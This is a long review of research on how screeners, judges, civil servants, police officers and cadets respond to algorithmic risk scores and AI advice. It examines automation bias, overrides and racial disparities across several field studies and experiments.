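A score can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose two loan officers both think an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting. One sees a large "30%" on the screen and refuses the loan. The other sees no number, thinks about the family's leaking roof, and approves it.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, looked for this effect in 2,140 online workers. Half dealt with pretrial release and half with government loans for home improvements. Some workers estimated risks and others made decisions, because asking the deciding workers for an estimate would itself have made them think about risk. Some workers in each group saw a risk score. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant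 as a stand-in for what the deciding workers believed.

In the loan task, workers who saw a score refused more applicants at every level of perceived risk. This shift reduced lending by 8.3 per cent, compared with a simulation in which the score changed only their estimates of risk. In the pretrial task, the score made decisions more sensitive to differences in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent.

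The loan result is more convincing than the pretrial result, because the pretrial averages may be misleading. If the unaided group puts a defendant's risk at 40 per cent on average, one worker may think it is 20 and another 60, so the decision depends a good deal on who makes it. If both workers see "40%" on the screen, their estimates will probably be closer to 40. Their decisions will then follow the average more closely and look more sensitive to risk, even if neither worker has started to care more about risk. This could account for some of the pretrial effect, but it would not explain why people who saw a score refused more loans at every level of risk.

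A child-welfare screener similarly has to weigh the danger of doing nothing against the harm of a needless investigation, which can frighten a family and take an investigator away from another child. The program shows a score only for the danger of doing nothing.

### The score at the Allegheny hotline

The early version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimated both the chance that each child in a report would go into care and the chance of another call to the hotline about that child. As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, the program converted both into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score for any child in the family. A family with a 15 for another call and a 17 for going into care received a 17, as did a family with those scores reversed, although another call is a good deal less alarming than going into care.

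The county meant the score to help most when the call was vague or incomplete. A high enough score for the risk of going into care also triggered the default described earlier, so the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. A screener who left such a report open might have anchored on the score, agreed with it, or wanted to avoid talking to the supervisor.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks spent time with the hotline's staff for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She reported that screeners, who rated the risk to a child before running the program, had asked to change their ratings after seeing the score. An intake staff member told her that when a screener's research does not match the score, the screener has usually missed something.

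The county replied to the book that the tool supports screeners' judgment and does not replace it. This does not really answer the point about ratings, because screeners could start treating a mismatch as their own mistake without the tool replacing their judgment. But a request to change a rating is weak evidence of bias. A screener who rechecks the records because of a high score and finds an old police report has a good reason to revise the rating. Eubanks's account shows that some screeners wanted to move their ratings towards the score, but not how far they would have moved them or whether they had learned anything new before asking.

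### Wrong scores on real families

For a time, a technical fault caused the county's program to show screeners some wrong scores for real children. Some database searches returned zeros, so the program sometimes treated a family as having no record of a certain kind when it did have one. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what screeners did between August 2016 and December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

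Screeners took the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the highest-risk flag. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent.

The officials did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the highest-risk flag whatever score was displayed, even when an error had lowered it by more than 12 points.

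Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They held back only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66 per cent of all cases displayed with the flag and 57 per cent of those that should not have had it. This difference is in the right direction but small. Some of the investigations of wrongly flagged families may have been justified, because a family that should have scored 17 instead of 18 is still at risk.

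In a 2022 extension with a somewhat different set of cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared families with the same correct score, adjusting for the kind of allegation, the month and the individual screener. A wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, which they describe as a slight tendency towards automation bias. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could range from nothing to a fourfold increase in the odds.

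The extension also contains a result that casts some doubt on how well screeners detected errors. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for families who had the same correct score and had it displayed. If screeners had merely ignored the false number, the odds should have been equal. A score that is too low can hardly make screeners keener to investigate, so these families must have differed in some other way. The difference may come from the fault itself, which replaced real entries with zeros. It therefore mainly affected families who had such entries, and screeners could see those entries in the county's own system. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the fact that the fault did not affect cases at random as a crucial limitation.

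Many screeners may therefore never have noticed that a score was wrong. They may have sent an investigator because the call and the history worried them, whatever the program displayed. The results rule out the strongest form of anchoring, in which the score alone determines the decision, but not a weaker influence. They would look much the same if screeners would have investigated 70 per cent of these families without any score, and a falsely low score reduced that to 60 per cent.

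Vaccaro and Waldo's online participants had a short profile and no way to discover that a score was false. The screeners had information from the caller and the records, and those who had worked there before 2016 were used to deciding without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both the information and this experience helped, and ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

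### Newer screeners, race and outcomes

In a 2022 study of screeners' experience, Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. The senior screeners were also far more likely to investigate overall. The closer match may arise because people who learn the job with a score on the screen never develop a separate sense of risk. It could also have a simpler explanation, that newcomers know less and are right to rely on the program more. The study measured agreement with the scores, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

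Research on racial disparities gives further evidence that screeners depart from the tool. Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and estimated that the investigation rates of Black and white children would have differed by 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and that screeners reduced the difference to 9 per cent. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found smaller disparities in screeners' decisions than in the tool's recommendations, and found that disparities did not change significantly after the tool was introduced.

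These results make it unlikely that screeners simply adopt the score. But they compare screeners with a hypothetical office that always follows the algorithm, and a screener can fall well short of that and still give the score too much weight. For example, a screener who raises an estimate from 8 to 14 after seeing a score of 16 has departed from the score, despite moving most of the way towards it.

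Studies of outcomes provide even less evidence about anchoring, although outcomes matter more to families. Outcomes could improve because officials weigh an accurate score sensibly or because they drift towards it without thinking. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' first study, the share of investigated reports that led to services for the family rose from 18 to 21 per cent after the tool's introduction. The county's 2019 impact evaluation also found that screeners identified more children who needed help, but it found no evidence that they had become more consistent with one another. If they had all moved their estimates strongly towards the score, their decisions should have become more alike. *Better Together?*, a field experiment in another county, found fewer hospital admissions for injuries among children whose caseworkers could see a score.

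To measure this pull directly, an agency would need a screener's ratings from before and after she saw the score, ideally with the score withheld at random in some cases. According to Eubanks, Allegheny's screeners were already recording the first rating. If the county had let them add a second rating without erasing the first, it could have measured how far their ratings moved and whether they moved less when the score was wrong.

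## How judges use pretrial and sentencing risk scores

In many American courts, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial or how long to send an offender to prison. Field studies in Kentucky, Virginia, Wisconsin and a large mid-Atlantic city give little support to critics' fear that judges rubber-stamp the scores. The studies also give little evidence that most judges correct the scores' mistakes, though courts keep judges in charge partly in the hope that they will.

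### What a judge receives

The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, calculates risk from nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge gets two scores on six-level scales, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A separate formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate. It recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge does not have to follow the recommendation.

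In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) points out that the same prediction can support different recommendations, because it is a policy choice whether a 20 per cent chance of a missed court date justifies bail. Judges may therefore reject a recommendation even if they believe the score.

Judges have more reasons to depart from a risk score's recommendation at sentencing than before trial. In one mid-Atlantic city, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A sentencing judge may have other aims as well. She may think that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old but still deserves the shorter sentence.

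### Kentucky's judges change course, then drift back

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* In June 2011 a new policy required judges to consider the assessment. It recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could still set it.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened next. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase was gone by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

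The policy freed fewer people from jail than the 13-point figure might suggest. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. Part of the difference between 13 and 4 may come from defendants who would have paid bail. Sparing them the payment counts toward the 13 points but doesn't raise the release rate, since they would have gone home either way.

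The complacency model described earlier would predict the opposite of this drift, with judges relying on the tool more as uneventful months went by. But a judge who follows a lenient recommendation may well hear about it if the person she releases commits a crime, whereas she never finds out if someone she jailed would have caused no trouble. Over several years, this uneven feedback could make lenient recommendations look worse than they are, though the drift may also have simpler causes, such as fading attention to the reform.

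Albright estimated how much of the early change came from the recommendation itself. The risk calculation stayed the same in June 2011, and high-risk defendants received no new recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail became 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to that group.

That figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also made judges consult risk levels that some of them had ignored. Albright checked how often judges had already used the risk levels by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. They had done so in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants just below the high-risk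 threshold.

The recommendation affected even cases in which the score could have given the judge almost no information. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces if a released defendant commits a crime. The data cover 2011 to 2013, so they do not show whether this effect outlasted the drift.

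Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This difference suggests that judges used discretion, since judges who always followed the tool would have treated defendants with equal scores alike. It need not mean that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently, because defendants with the same risk level can face different charges, and judges in some counties may depart from the recommendations more than judges in others. Whatever the cause, Black defendants gained less from the policy than they would have if judges had followed the recommendations. At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, screeners' departures from the algorithm narrowed the racial gap.

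### Sentencing in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's judges also changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, but without the benefits its supporters had expected. The 2019 version reported that people convicted of felonies received longer sentences if their scores were high and shorter ones if their scores were low. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

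Judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower the prison population, but there was no net reduction in incarceration, according to the abstract of Stevenson's talk, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). The abstract also mentions racial disparities in the score and in how judges applied it.

Stevenson and Doleac take the pattern in the judges' departures from the recommendations as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Albright lists the study among research suggesting that decision-makers respond to an algorithm differently depending on the age or social position of the person being assessed. If Virginia's judges were deliberately lenient towards the young, the failure to reduce reoffending would be a consequence of that choice rather than evidence of poor prediction.

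A statewide average can also hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that use of the tool varied widely and that judges disagreed about whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

None of these results shows what judges do when a recommendation is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from sentencing guidelines, a simpler and older kind of tool. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright describes, examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges imposed. Judges therefore do make errors of commission, or at least let other people's miscalculations shift their sentences toward the mistaken recommendation.

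### A randomized trial in Dane County

In Dane County, researchers randomly assigned whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They could calculate the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it, so they could estimate how often the judge's decision would have matched it anyway. The percentages below come from their counts.

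| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases after seeing its recommendations, but also in 70 per cent of cases without seeing them, so the high agreement rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The judge also rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail after seeing them. Without the recommendations, the judge disagreed with the tool in 30 per cent of cases, and seeing them reduced that by 5.6 percentage points, or almost a fifth. This did not make the judge harsher or more lenient overall, but it changed who had to post bail.

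*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* looks at the trial as a whole. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, looks more closely at how the effects differed between groups. It also found little overall effect. There were hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at all risk levels and stricter towards men with high scores. Racial differences did not change substantially.

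The trial also suggests that a judge who cites a high score when setting bail may have intended to set it anyway, since the Dane County judge often set bail without seeing a score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial decisions.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dane County fits that conclusion, but Kentucky's first years are an exception, and immigration detention may be another. Albright describes a 2024 study by Hausman in which releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after its software stopped recommending release, although the software's predictions changed at the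 same time.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether the tool improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong. Like Kentucky's judges, they can see the mistake when a released defendant misses a court date, but not when a judge jails someone who would have turned up. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also undermines any simple comparison of a tool with a judge, because when a judge jails someone the tool would have released, nobody knows what that person would have done if released.

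Ben-Michael and colleagues used random assignment to compare a judge's mistakes with and without the tool, although they could not count all the mistakes in either group. Suppose each group in a trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, G, would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of these people without the tool and 600 with it, she imposes unnecessary bail on G − 620 people in the first group and G − 600 in the second. She therefore makes 20 more of these mistakes with the tool, whatever G is.

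The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The same method can give only upper and lower limits for the tool on its own, because no defendant's bail decision was based on the tool alone. Within those limits, following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for defendants who were not white.

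Much of the judge's advantage over the tool comes from the tool being harsher. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If 5 per cent is close to the share who would have committed one on a signature bond, at least 31 per cent of all defendants would have had to post bail unnecessarily under the tool. The judge set bail in about 25 per cent of cases, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 20 per cent for her. She could do better than the tool on this measure without being any better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

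The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judge alone clearly does better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a missed violent offence. For missed court dates, an unnecessary cash bail has to count at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date, so a county that considers cash bail a minor burden would have no clear reason to prefer the judge alone.

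Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, and it made more mistakes. Newer models are far more capable, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how they would perform. No judge saw its answers, so the test does not show whether judges would defer to a language model.

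### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges, based on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended release in 84 per cent of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

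Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not look better merely for being strict or lenient. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. If a judge had released everyone, the researchers could have used that judge's cases to see how often defendants in general missed court or committed new crimes. No judge was quite that lenient, but many came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or committed new crimes, and extended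 the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for defendants below each of a range of risk scores.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or committed a new crime by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise.

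The figures have an odd implication. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those got into trouble. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent would have done so if the court had released everyone. For both figures to be right, the people in jail must have been much safer than the people who went home, with only about 9 per cent getting into trouble:

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9

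Judges probably were not jailing the safest defendants. The extended line may be too low at the end, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. Even a small error there would change the 9 per cent figure considerably, because that figure comes from dividing by the small share of defendants in jail. But when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Most judges' overrides probably did harm, though it is less certain that they were worse than chance.

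Every judge in the study had the tool, so the study does not show that judges would have done better without it. It also contradicts the Dane County trial less directly than it seems to. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with a harsher tool, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. A judge can be right to release more people than a tool recommends and still be worse than the tool at choosing whom to release.

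The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little information of their own. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report and without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did include some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the exact charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used such facts well. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. This would be expected if judges learn mainly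 from the mistakes they can see, and it may also help to explain Kentucky's drift.

Differences in skill persisted from the first half of each judge's cases to the second, so they were not just luck. They were not significantly related to experience, political affiliation or having a law degree, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified the better judges from override rates alone.

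## Whether civil servants and cadets defer more to algorithms than to people

A judge who sets bail because of a high risk score might have done the same if a probation officer had written "high risk" in a memo. The court studies cannot show whether she would have, because none of them gave judges the same advice from a person. Researchers test this by giving everyone identical advice, along with evidence against it, and telling some people that the advice comes from software and others that it comes from a human expert. If people follow the advice more often when they think software produced it, the label must be the reason.

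In a test of this kind, the Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had given it. Dutch civil servants and American cadets showed no such preference for the algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, argue that studying automation bias requires comparing how people respond to algorithmic and human advice. Earlier experiments with criminal risk scores compared people who saw a score with people who saw no advice, so the score might have influenced them simply because it looked like an expert's number. Those experiments also gave participants no evidence that contradicted the score. However, comparing algorithmic with human advice cannot show whether people follow both too readily.

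### A score that contradicts the written review

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a short written review by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative review and often had the best one, so anyone who dismissed her had to disregard the written reviews.

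Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The scenario was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a record of good work.

The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

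| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the two citizen experiments, citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the human consultants, at 11.1 and 10.5 per cent respectively. Given the margin of error, the true rate for the algorithm could be roughly 8 to 15 per cent, so the result rules out a strong preference for algorithms but not a slight one. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

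Someone choosing at random would have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher a third of the time, so participants gave the score very little weight compared with the review. It is hard to say whether they were right, because nobody knows which of the three fictional teachers deserved dismissal. If the scores really were 95 per cent accurate, most participants may have relied on them too little.

The table also put the review right beside the score, so nobody had to look for the contrary evidence. In Skitka's studies, students likewise showed no preference for the computer when both sources were on the page, but they followed many wrong instructions when they had to check the gauges themselves. The Dutch experiments therefore suggest that people do not favour software when the conflicting evidence is in front of them. The experiments do not show whether an official would search a thick file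 as carefully after advice from software as after advice from a colleague.

Each participant also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used. Only 21 per cent of the citizens who saw the algorithm's scores knew that public bodies used algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could become more common as officials get used to systems that perform well, which is also a concern under the complacency model described earlier.

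### When the score fits a stereotype

Officials may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or something they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. To test for this, in the last two experiments they varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. She had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The figures below include only participants of Dutch descent and again show how many dismissed her.

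| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan name (47 of 383 people, compared with 35 of 409), but the evidence is thin. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers had registered their prediction beforehand, but the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083.

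Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of one percentage point. The gap between the two sources could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that stereotypes matter less when the advice comes from software. But it provides hardly any direct evidence that stereotypes affect how people use an algorithm's advice.

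The design also cannot distinguish between two kinds of discrimination, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. A participant who wanted to dismiss her whatever her score would make the same choice as one who found a low score more believable because of her name, but only the second would be following advice selectively. Giving El Amrani the score of 8 in some cases would have helped to separate the two.

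The pattern was reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss El Amrani than a teacher with a Dutch name. They took the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for closer checks with an algorithm that used nationality as a factor, and officials had wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal.

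Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. This is plausible, but they did not test it and had no data from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Their best evidence comes from the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. In this group, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, but the difference was not significant. However, differences are harder to detect in a smaller group, and people who had heard of such algorithms may already have been more sceptical before the scandal. The comparison also covers only the source of the score, not the teacher's name.

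The civil servants may have given the answers they considered acceptable, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but less likely. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how the same officials would treat a real applicant once the scandal was no longer in the news.

### Police officers and the escape route they expected

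Officials also have professional hunches, which need not involve stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied how such hunches affected 124 Dutch police officers' use of AI advice. The officers read up to three reports, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. After each, they had to help seal off the area by going to one of two places, and a mock AI recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place the police would normally favour. For the robbery, this was the place near the highway, because people who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars.

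Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. When the AI gave no explanation, trust averaged 5.26 for recommendations that matched the usual police view and 4.73 for those that did not. Among officers who also read a one-sentence explanation, such as that robbers often flee by the highway, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. The explanations had no significant effect. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports that retired police officers trusted a crime-prediction system more when it gave explanations in both words and pictures, but did not make better decisions.

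Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about trust than for the claim about following. An officer who would have driven to the highway anyway agrees with the AI without being influenced by it, and the analysis excluded cases in which officers received no recommendation. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but each extra point of trust raised the odds by only about 28 per cent. A recommendation that matched the usual view gained about 0.38 points of trust, which on that estimate would raise the odds of following it by about 10 per cent.

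Nor is it necessarily a bias to trust advice more when it agrees with one's own view. Suppose an officer and the AI each pick the right place 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the AI is right with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

When the AI and an officer disagree, the AI is right only half the time. An officer who knew this would trust the AI much more when it agreed with her. The officers' trust differed by only about half a point between the two cases, and on average they rated even unexpected recommendations above the midpoint of 4.

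This habit can still do harm when officers and the AI make the same mistakes. Selten and colleagues note that officers are unlikely to correct an AI's error if it matches their own prejudice, and that they may not follow a fairer system because its advice contradicts their views. An officer who routinely sends patrols to the wrong neighbourhood will see nothing odd when software trained on old police records recommends the same place. The experiment did not include advice from a person, so officers might be just as selective with a colleague.

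### What children's services staff say about their tools

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 people in children's services in Britain and the United States about three decision aids. Nine combined the aid's output with their own judgment, five ignored it, and one deferred to it, with some people counted in more than one group. Five of the 13 were not using the aid in their work, so they could only describe what they would do.

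The one who deferred had said that she wouldn't let the tool guide her decision even if it raised five warning flags about a family. Snow then described a child who had five flags but had given the practitioner no cause for concern when they met. The interviewee said she would investigate immediately. Like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire alert, she knew a sensible rule and did not apply it. Snow thinks she may have been cautious rather than deferential. No interviewee chose to leave a worrying case alone because the tool scored it low, which would have been clearer evidence of deference.

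Several of the people who ignored their tool misunderstood it. Some believed that it could not take account of what a social worker sees on a home visit, although both AI tools used case notes. One objected that it might not be "100% accurate every time". Another went to a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died. An official might reasonably lose faith in the tool after that, especially since its data were often out of date.

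Much like the police officers, some users of the tool said they were comfortable with it because it usually agreed with them. One user could look at a family's history, predict a very high score, and usually be right. Software that only repeats what she already thinks will seldom lead her into an error of commission or correct an error of her own.

Thirteen interviews cannot show how common deference is, and people may not notice when they defer. But *Better Together?* reports a randomized trial whose results support the interview findings. Child-protection workers who saw risk scores shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but did not follow the scores mechanically.

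### West Point cadets and unidentified aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail. An adviser then gave its own identification, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries.

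Neither group clearly deferred more to the AI than to a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For civilians, the corresponding rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was significant. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, without explaining the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers much less often than civilians.

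The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the civilians treated the two almost alike. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other.

Kahn and colleagues then looked only at the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. The civilians followed wrong advice far more often.

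| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer, as a share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows describe the same kind of error as a share of different totals. The percentages in the second row are about twice as high because about half of the advice was right.

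The last row is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected about 89 per cent of its correct advice. That is hard to believe, since they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The paper describes these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the total number of easier trials in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

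### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and those who choose a military career may differ from other young people before they start classes.

The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' errors may have come from sensibly deferring to it. The difference between the groups remained in the model behind the estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which adjusts for practice scores. But five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have fully removed the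 effect of skill.

The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. But deciding whether to trust an AI is a different matter, and may depend on what people have seen AI do since the first survey. The researchers also accept that the cadets were more familiar with AI partly because of tools that had spread since 2022.

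The comparison group came from a larger study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in that study varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a way that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate their understanding. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the study's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. If a little knowledge does make people overconfident, a short introductory course could make officials more willing to follow wrong advice.

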